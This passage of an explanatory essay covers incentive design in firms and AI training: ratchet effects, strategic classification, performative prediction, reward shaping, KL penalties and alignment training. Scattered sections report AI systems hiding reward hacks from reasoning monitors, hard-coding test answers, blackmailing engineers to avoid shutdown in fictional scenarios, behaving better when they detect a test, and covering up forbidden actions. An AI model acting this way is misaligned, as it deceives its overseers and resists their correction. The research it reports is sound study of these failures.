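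In the same model, the agent honestly reports that a task can't be solved, instead of cheating and concealing the cheating, if the reward for such reports is high enough. That reward must be at least 0.87 with one monitor and 0.70 with three independent ones. These thresholds follow from assumed detection rates, so they aren't evidence of how often real models conceal cheating. *Fixed or just hidden?* also reports the same outcomes with an actual learning algorithm, but the check covered only one algorithm and an agent that knows which tasks it can solve.

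A mistake at Google provided some evidence from a real model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61 percent. But the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, and features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions.

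If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who watched only the model's language would have concluded that it was cheating much less.

Mentions of hacking might have declined for another reason, such as the model's reasoning changing as it got better at the tasks. To check, Google looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible and so was not under pressure from the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

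In both of these cases the monitor stays the same while the model learns. Agarwal and colleagues instead trained two models together, as in the inspection game. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then let the program pass or proposed a test that it predicted the program would fail. Both started as a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters.

They scored each outcome by its value to the principal: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let through, 0.5 for a wrong program that it caught, 0.1 for a refusal to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for a wrong program that it missed. A controller chose the training rewards separately, from eight sets. It trained both models under one set for a while, measured the value to the principal, and then chose again.

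Over 80 rounds, the share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. The share stayed at about 60 percent under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2 percent when the solver trained without an auditor. On 400 tasks from a different benchmark, a solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers 56.8 percent of the time, while one trained with a simple fixed reward did so 84 percent of the time. The first solver also declined to answer much more often, however, and solved fewer tasks.

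This suggests that adjusting rewards as the models adapt can work better than leaving them fixed. But the experiment included only one training run per method, and the principal has to decide how many correct answers to give up for fewer wrong ones. The experiment also does not test whether a larger penalty makes an auditor less vigilant, because the sets of rewards differed in several ways at once. The auditor's job is unusually easy to check in programming, since anyone can run the tests.

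### Targets that rise with results

A principal also learns from good results and often uses them to set the next target. This can produce a ratchet effect, in which agents hold back because doing well now will make their job harder later.

Suppose a salesperson can sell 100 units a year without strain and up to 120 with extra effort, which costs them the equivalent of $4 per extra unit. The company pays $10 for each unit above the target and deducts $10 for each unit below it. The target is 100 in the first year and equals first-year sales in the second.

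| First-year sales | First-year gain | Second-year target | Second-year gain from selling 120 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $200 − $80 = $120 | 120 | $0 − $80 = −$80 | $40 |
| 100 | $0 | 100 | $200 − $80 = $120 | $120 |

The salesperson does better by holding back in the first year, and the company loses 20 sales. Each extra unit sold in the first year earns the salesperson $10 but costs $4 in effort and, by raising the next target, reduces second-year earnings by $10, for a net loss of $4. If the target rose by only half of any excess, second-year earnings would fall by $5 instead. Each extra unit would then bring a net gain of $1, so the salesperson would work at full effort in both years. In this example, the salesperson gains from holding back when the target rises by more than 60 percent of the excess.

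The company could also avoid the problem by promising to keep the target at 100, if the salesperson believed it. But after seeing sales of 120, the company would want to break its promise, much as the inspector wants to stop inspecting once everyone obeys. A salesperson who expects this will hold back despite the promise.

Factory workers have done the same thing. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in an American machine shop in the 1940s, reported in 1952 that operators on piece rates agreed on a ceiling for their earnings. They stopped there even when they could easily have made more, because they expected management to cut the rate if they went above it. Roy's first-hand account is valuable because workers have good reason to hide this from their managers, but one machine shop can't show how common the practice was.

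A target can keep getting harder without causing a ratchet effect. The English government repeatedly cut the maximum wait for planned operations, but it applied the same limit to every hospital. A hospital that shortened its waits early did not get a tougher limit as a result, so it had little reason to hold back.

### Rules that people prepare for

Schools, banks and employers increasingly use classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as accept and reject. Applicants who know which traits a classifier uses can change those traits before applying. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with more books tend to do better in class. If the school admits children based on the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

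They model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected gains by changing their features if that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features.

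Suppose that the children who will do well at a school are those from homes with more than 100 books, that each additional book costs 0.04, and that a family will spend any amount less than 2 to get its child admitted. If the school admits everyone with more than 100 books, any family with at least 52 will buy enough to qualify. A school that anticipates this can require at least 150 instead. A family with 101 books will then buy the 49 it needs for 1.96, but a family with 100 won't, because it would have to pay 2. The school therefore admits exactly the children who will do well, even though it has published its rule and every family responds selfishly.

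The school achieves this at the expense of families it wanted to admit, because those with 101 to 149 books have to buy more. The Jury's score doesn't include that cost. It also treats every change as gaming, which makes sense when applicants buy books they don't read, but not when a rule leads them to study harder.

Hardt and colleagues argue that a rule is hard to keep secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. They designed an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal classifier from examples when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as they do with books, where the cost depends only on how many more a family needs. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, the algorithm beat a standard classifier when there was even a small amount of gaming, and even when the researchers' estimates of the spammers' costs were substantially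 wrong.

They prove that, with more complicated costs, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best classifier in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a comparable assumption, that no efficient algorithm can always find even a classifier that small changes wouldn't improve.

### Predictions that change what they predict

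A school can also wait for families to respond, then train a new classifier on the latest applicants. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the effects of this kind of retraining in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Strategic classification is a special case, but a prediction can be performative without anyone gaming it. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make a default more likely.

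In this invented example, the share of borrowers who default is 6 percent plus half the share the bank predicted. The bank first predicts 6 percent, then retrains its model each year on the latest results.

| Year | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 11.6% |

The figures approach 12 percent, where the prediction comes true because 6 + 12/2 = 12. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, meaning a model that best fits the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data gives the same model.

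They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ and β describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. γ is the loss's least upward curvature around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope can change with the parameters or the data. Each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value.

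For the bank, which minimises squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the example ε is 0.5, and the prediction's distance from 12 percent halves each year, from 6 points to 3 to 1.5. If each point of predicted defaults added 1.2 points of actual ones, a prediction of 6 percent would lead to 13 percent, then 22, then 32, until every borrower defaulted.

Retraining can also swing back and forth forever. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts a clear run. Each prediction then makes the opposite one correct, so an app that learns from yesterday's traffic is wrong every day. A tiny change in the prediction, across the point where drivers change their minds, reverses the outcome, so no finite ε describes the response.

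The guarantee doesn't cover most modern AI systems. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, it no longer holds if any one of its conditions fails, and the loss of a large neural network generally doesn't curve upwards everywhere as the theorem requires. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit scorer built with real data about borrowers, but they had to assume how borrowers would respond. The test is therefore better evidence of what feedback can do than of how strong it is in actual lending.

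Even if retraining converges, the result may be bad. At the bank's stable point, it correctly predicts that 12 percent of borrowers will default, but that is twice as many as would default if it predicted no defaults at all. Predicting none would be wrong, because 6 percent would still default, but the bank's average squared error would also be lower, at 0.06 instead of about 0.11. Retraining doesn't lead to this better prediction because each round selects the model that best fits the defaults that have already happened, without accounting for how many there would have been under a different model.

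*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest error, once each model's effect on the data is counted. This can happen when ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range in which retraining is guaranteed to converge. A company could then keep retraining until its model stopped changing and end up with the worst one available. Perdomo and colleagues show that the gap between the stable model and the best one must be small if feedback is weak and the loss never changes abruptly with the data, so a stable model is a reasonable choice in those cases.

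The model with the lowest error isn't necessarily good for people either. In another of their examples, a model predicts the toss of a coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With moderate feedback, the model with the lowest error predicts heads with a probability of 83 percent when the true probability is 77 percent. Exaggerating lowers the model's error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A lender or recommender that minimised its error like this would have an incentive to make people more predictable, whether or not that was good for them.

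## Designing rewards that hold up

The school that expected families to buy books raised its threshold and still admitted the right children. Others who set rewards can plan for agents' responses too, but no single design deals with unmeasured work, bad luck, delayed harm and gaming together. Each remedy also has a drawback, as when the school's higher threshold made families buy more books.

### Work that is hard to measure

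When a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured work, the principal can reduce the bonus or pay a flat fee instead, as in home remodelling. The agent will then put less effort into the measured work. Safelite, for example, would have missed a 44 percent rise in output per worker if it had kept paying hourly wages.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can also encourage a task by restricting the activities that compete with it. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to spend the day selling, so the employer can allow some personal business in working hours. An official on a fixed salary lacks that incentive, so the employer sets stricter rules. Rigid bureaucratic rules may therefore be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure, though in the model they also rule out some activities that are worth more to the employee than they cost the employer.

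A principal can also separate tasks that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure, and assign them to different people. A school could pay one teacher a bonus for teaching basic skills and another a salary for teaching higher-order thinking. The bonus then wouldn't lead the first teacher to neglect higher-order lessons, because the second is responsible for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers who share many small tasks. In their model, it is best to give one worker all the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest, with weaker incentives and less total work.

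They also find that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. The rate needed to get a worker to do any of a task depends on that worker's total workload, so two workers who share it must each be paid the full rate, and each bears the risk from the noise. If risk aversion r is 2, the noise has variance 0.5 and the rate b is 0.5, the risk costs 0.125 with one worker and 0.25 with two.

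In the model, a principal can divide work more freely than in practice, as Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge. Someone assembling a clock can always trade care for speed, so a principal can't assign the care to someone else. The model also leaves out tasks that make each other easier. If good lessons in basic skills also help with higher-order thinking, as the Indian trial suggested, splitting the job could lose that benefit.

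Subjective evaluation avoids splitting the job, because a supervisor can consider everything, including help given to colleagues and whether a good result was luck. But supervisors have favourites, and the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel showed in 1996 that a firm may respond by making pay depend less on supervisors' ratings, which also weakens the incentive to work. Employees may also spend time pleasing the supervisor, and many supervisors avoid giving low ratings. Having several people rate each employee reduces the effect of one person's favouritism but takes more time.

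Chatbots trained on people's ratings have a similar problem. Anthropic found in 2023 that AI assistants often gave users appealing but inaccurate answers, partly because of this training.

### Bad luck and comparison with peers

Subtracting neighbouring districts' results from a salesperson's own removes the effect of luck they share, but it also gives the salesperson a reason to make the neighbours do worse.

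Suppose two salespeople each earn $10 for every unit by which they outsell the other. An hour of selling adds 2 units and earns $20. An hour spent hiding leads from the colleague reduces the colleague's sales by 3 units and earns $30, although the company loses sales. If the company compares each salesperson with the average of 30 others, hiding leads from one of them lowers the average by only 0.1 units and earns $1. Comparing people who work far apart also helps, but they share less of the same luck, so the comparison removes less of it.

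In the 1990s, football leagues began awarding three points for a win instead of two. The economists Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that Spanish teams then attacked more but also committed more fouls, and didn't score more goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Lazear's argument that firms should pay workers more equally where cooperation matters, so that workers have less reason to undermine each other.

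Workers who are compared with one another may also limit their effort together. Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied fruit pickers on a British farm who earned less for a given amount of fruit when their co-workers picked more. After the farm switched to ordinary piece rates, productivity rose by at least 50 percent. Under the earlier scheme, the pickers had held back only where they could see one another, which suggests that they were enforcing an agreement and not just being kind.

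Reinforcement learning often uses comparison without these drawbacks. The baseline in the policy gradient can be the average score of several answers to the same question, which corrects for the question's difficulty. If the model writes the answers separately, nothing in one answer can make another worse.

### Harm that appears later

A bank that pays a loan officer a bonus as soon as a customer signs gives the officer no financial reason to care whether the customer repays. With deferred pay, the bank withholds the bonus until it can see how the loan turned out.

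Suppose the bonus is $1,000, and a careful check takes effort the officer values at $200 but cuts the chance of default from 30 to 5 percent. If the bank pays the bonus immediately, the check earns the officer nothing. If the bank waits three years and cancels the bonus on a default, the check adds 25 percent of $1,000, or $250, to the expected bonus, which is more than the effort. But people value later money less. If the officer values a dollar in three years at 70 cents today, the check is worth only $175, and the bank has to raise the bonus to about $1,143 to make it worthwhile. The officer also risks losing the bonus to defaults that no check could have prevented.

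The bank can instead pay at once and reserve the right to take the money back, which avoids the delay but is hard to enforce against someone who has left the bank or spent the money. Both methods also depend on someone discovering the harm. The Wells Fargo board cancelled or recovered tens of millions of dollars in pay from John Stumpf, the bank's chief executive until 2016. By then, employees had been opening unauthorised accounts for more than a decade.

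An AI developer can rarely wait years before updating a model. During training, the grader therefore has to predict later harm, and the reward is only as accurate as that prediction.

### Gaming a rule that everyone knows

Adding measures makes gaming harder if faking one doesn't help with the others. The secret inspections in the Chinese factories would have done this if the bonus had depended on them. Paying people on several measures also made them less likely to mistake any one measure for the goal. However, each measure takes time to collect, and even a long list may leave out something important.

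Random audits let a principal check a few cases thoroughly instead of checking every case badly. The inspection game shows why the principal should commit to an audit rate in advance rather than audit only when cheating seems common. The economist Benjamin Olken tested government audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Auditing every project instead of 4 percent of them reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. But officials' relatives then got more project jobs, so some corruption apparently shifted to a form that the auditors were less likely to punish.

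A principal can also hide how much each measure counts. Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between reading and maths. A coin toss at the end then picks one subject, and the teacher earns $100 for each hour spent on it. Spending all 10 hours on one subject pays either $1,000 or nothing, while spending five on each guarantees $500. Both choices pay $500 on average, so a teacher who dislikes risk prefers the even split. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer have shown that this kind of uncertainty can work better than a published formula when agents know more than the principal about which task is easier for them.

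Keeping the reward weights secret makes it harder for people to know what the principal wants, and the weights may leak. Secrecy also helps less in AI training, because the ordinary policy gradient responds to average reward. Drawing the weights at random therefore has the same average effect as using their averages every time, but adds noise. Random audits with large penalties still work because they lower the average reward for cheating.

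### Paying for progress

A principal that knows which steps an agent should take can reward those steps. Otherwise it has to reward the final result, as Prendergast's construction firm did in Armenia. The choice also affects whether a machine learns at all, because one that is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by accident. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress.

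Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal (account quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

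Klassen reduces the problem to an agent moving along a short line of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal at the end. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. The table shows the reward the agent gets for stepping forward and then back.

| Reward rule | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
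| Original reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Add 3 for each step forward | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Add 3 forward, subtract 3 back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Under the second rule, the agent earns 1 on every round trip, so going back and forth forever earns more than collecting the 100. The third rule still gives the agent extra reward for moving forward but subtracts it when the agent retreats, so a round trip is as unprofitable as it was originally.

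Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy. The designer gives each state a number F, called its potential, such as its closeness to the goal. On each step the agent gets, on top of the original reward,

γ·F(next state) − F(state)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that the best policy with this addition is also the best policy without it, whatever potential the designer chooses.

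Over two steps, from state 0 to state 1 to state 2, the additions are γF(1) − F(0) and then γF(2) − F(1). The second comes one step later, so it counts as γ²F(2) − γF(1). The two terms with F(1) cancel, leaving γ²F(2) − F(0). Over a long run, the term for the latest state shrinks towards zero, leaving −F(0), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

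For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back. The added reward is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 on the way out and 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 on the way back. Because the second reward comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × −3 = −2.7, so the round trip adds nothing. If the task can end in several states, the potential should be zero in all of them, or the agent might choose an ending because of its potential.

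Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change which behaviour is best in some environments, unless it only rescales the original reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several common learning methods, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as building the potential into the learner's initial estimates. A good potential can therefore speed up learning and a misleading one can slow it down, but neither changes which behaviour is best.

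The theorem concerns the best policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Adding a potential also preserves any flaw in the original reward. In CoastRunners, it would not make finishing the race earn more reward than circling the lagoon. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that studies have found faster learning with potentials, but typically in grid worlds or other simple systems. It also reports that most successful robots have learned from ordinary progress rewards, which lack the theorem's guarantee.

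People can exploit progress rewards in the same way. If a gym paid members $10 for each kilo they lost and charged nothing for kilos they regained, members could profit by repeatedly losing and regaining the same weight. Charging $10 for each kilo regained would remove that profit, but few people would join.

### Rewarding means as if they were ends

A potential is used to reward changes in the agent's position. Rewarding the position itself can fail badly, as in the earlier example, where the system waits at an intermediate point for 50 per step because pursuing the goal averages only 10. If the designer instead gives that point a potential of 50, then without discounting the system gains 50 when it arrives, gains nothing while it waits, and loses 50 when it leaves.

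*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that even a small flaw in a reward can make it fail. In its three-state example, the proxy reward mixes the true reward with a state's value, which is the future reward a person would expect from that state. However small the share of value in the mixture, if the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to revisit, the system that maximises the proxy stays at the intermediate state forever and earns the lowest possible true reward.

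Rewards learned from people's choices can easily include things people value only as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Standard methods treat the choice as evidence of what the person finds rewarding in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if people choose between single steps based on what they expect to follow, then with unlimited data the standard method learns the value of each state and outputs it as the reward.

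In a 2018 experiment, an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward learned from human feedback. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and get a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high for being on the ladder. This is one game, and the theorem covers one tiny environment. The theorem's definition of mixing is also probably too strict for real cases, according to the paper. But the example suggests looking for trouble in goals that an agent can rarely reach and in useful intermediate points where it can stay.

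The obvious fix is to learn how much each action improves the person's prospects, which resembles a potential-based reward. Knox and colleagues (2024) found that this preserves the best policy if the learned reward is exact, but their agents did poorly when it was only approximate.

### Judging reasoning steps

Developers can also grade each step of a language model's reasoning. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one grader on people's judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions and another on whether the final answer was right. They used each grader to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The step grader's picks were correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the other grader's, but training the step grader required about 800,000 human labels.

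Training a model against a grader puts much more pressure on the grader than using it to pick among finished solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned step grading while developing its R1 model. It reported in 2025 that steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that a learned step grader led to reward hacking. Penalising a model's written reasoning carries another danger. When Google did this by accident, the model mentioned its hacks less without hacking less.

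MONA, a 2025 Google DeepMind training method, rewards an agent for its actions rather than its reasoning. Each action is reinforced only by its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of where it seems to be leading, not by later rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed that incentive because passing the tests later didn't increase the reward for writing them. However, an agent trained this way can't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise the value of its early steps.

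### Limits, better graders and second opinions

To keep a model from exploiting its grader, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises reward − λ·KL, where KL is the divergence of the trained model from the starting model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

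Suppose a model starts by hard-coding answers 1 percent of the time, which receives a reward of 1, and otherwise receives 0.3. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, hard-coding stays at about 4 percent. With λ = 0.1, hard-coding rises to 92 percent. The figures would be the same if the rare answer were an excellent honest solution with the same reward, because the penalty measures only how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that adding the penalty gave no measurable gain in true quality at a given distance from the starting model, which suggests that it works much like stopping training early.

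A better grader can separate real solutions from those that exploit a loophole. But when Beigi and colleagues closed some loopholes, the model they trained switched to others. A developer therefore needs to find nearly all of them, and many tasks have no complete set of tests.

Using several reward models and counting only the lowest score gives some protection from flaws nobody has found. If three models give a padded answer 9, 9 and 3 and a concise one 7, 7 and 6, the padded answer has the higher average but the concise one has the higher lowest score, so it wins. This fails when all the models share a flaw, as they may if they were trained on the same data. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such groups of models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Running several models takes more computation, and counting the lowest score can penalise a good but unusual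 answer.

### Treating the reward as a clue

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design. The agent treats its reward as evidence, rather than a literal statement, of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but the robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. If grass were harmful, the designer would have seen the robot behave badly in testing and written a different reward, so the robot can infer that grass is fine. Since there was no lava in testing, the designer would have written the same reward whether or not lava was harmful. The reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot has to fall back on its initial beliefs.

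Suppose the robot estimates a 5 percent chance that crossing the lava does 100 points of damage, and crossing saves 3 steps worth 1 point each. Crossing is worth 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2 points on average, so the robot goes round. A robot that took its reward literally would cross, because it would count only the 3 points from the saved steps.

In the 2017 tests in small grid worlds, this approach avoided bad outcomes that a literal reading of the reward produced. But the robot has to recognise lava as new and start with reasonable beliefs about how harmful new things are. If it is too cautious, it will also avoid useful things the designer never thought of, such as a new bridge. Working out which other rewards the designer might have written also takes a lot of computation in complicated environments.

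### Relying on motives

All these remedies leave gaps, so employers also look for people who care about the work. A flat fee is best only if the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus (Proposition 1). Professional norms can create that willingness and direct it at things nobody measures. A nurse who takes the profession's standards seriously will check on a quiet patient even if no target covers it, and colleagues who share those standards may notice if the nurse doesn't. But norms take years to instil, and a profession can use them to protect its own members.

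Principals can also try to hire people who already have the right motives. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno varied how much applicants expected to earn in a new job as a village health promoter. Higher expected pay attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated, who stayed longer and performed better. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues found that advertising career prospects for a health job attracted less socially minded applicants on average. But the people hired that way were more talented and just as socially minded as other hires, and child malnutrition fell by 25 percent in the areas they served. So hiring for motivation can help, but a principal who assumes that ambitious applicants don't care about helping others may turn away the best candidates.

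AI developers can try to create such motives through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested ways to do this after the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

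| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons explained | 3% |
| Explained reasons, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

Every example in the first training set already showed the model resisting the temptation, so much of the difference came from explaining the reasons. The success of the advice examples is more surprising, because in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Their success depended on the quality of the answers. The benefit nearly vanished without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why.

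The advice-trained version also did best on a broader audit that the training had not targeted. Training on close copies of the test was less reliable. It nearly eliminated blackmail by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model still misbehaved more often than later ones in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored better because it recognised that it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that it scored 0 percent for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, but about 8 percent when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested.

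Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. However, that later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a reward favoured cheating. The researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in such training.

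OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a related experiment with worse results. It compared three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing to behave well, another on the same number about AI systems choosing to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. The versions differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. Their average scores didn't differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, including impossible coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

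These documents also explained why the AI systems chose as they did, so including reasons isn't enough. The results may differ because of the quality of the examples, Anthropic's use of its constitution, or the safety training that followed in Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and notes that it tried only one kind of document.

Like professional norms, teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour could help in situations that no reward covers. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong may also refuse to do things that nobody thought to test. But training may change less than it seems to. Writing for an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes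 that Claude has attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers who teach reasons therefore still need graders that don't reward cheating, and tests that they keep out of training.
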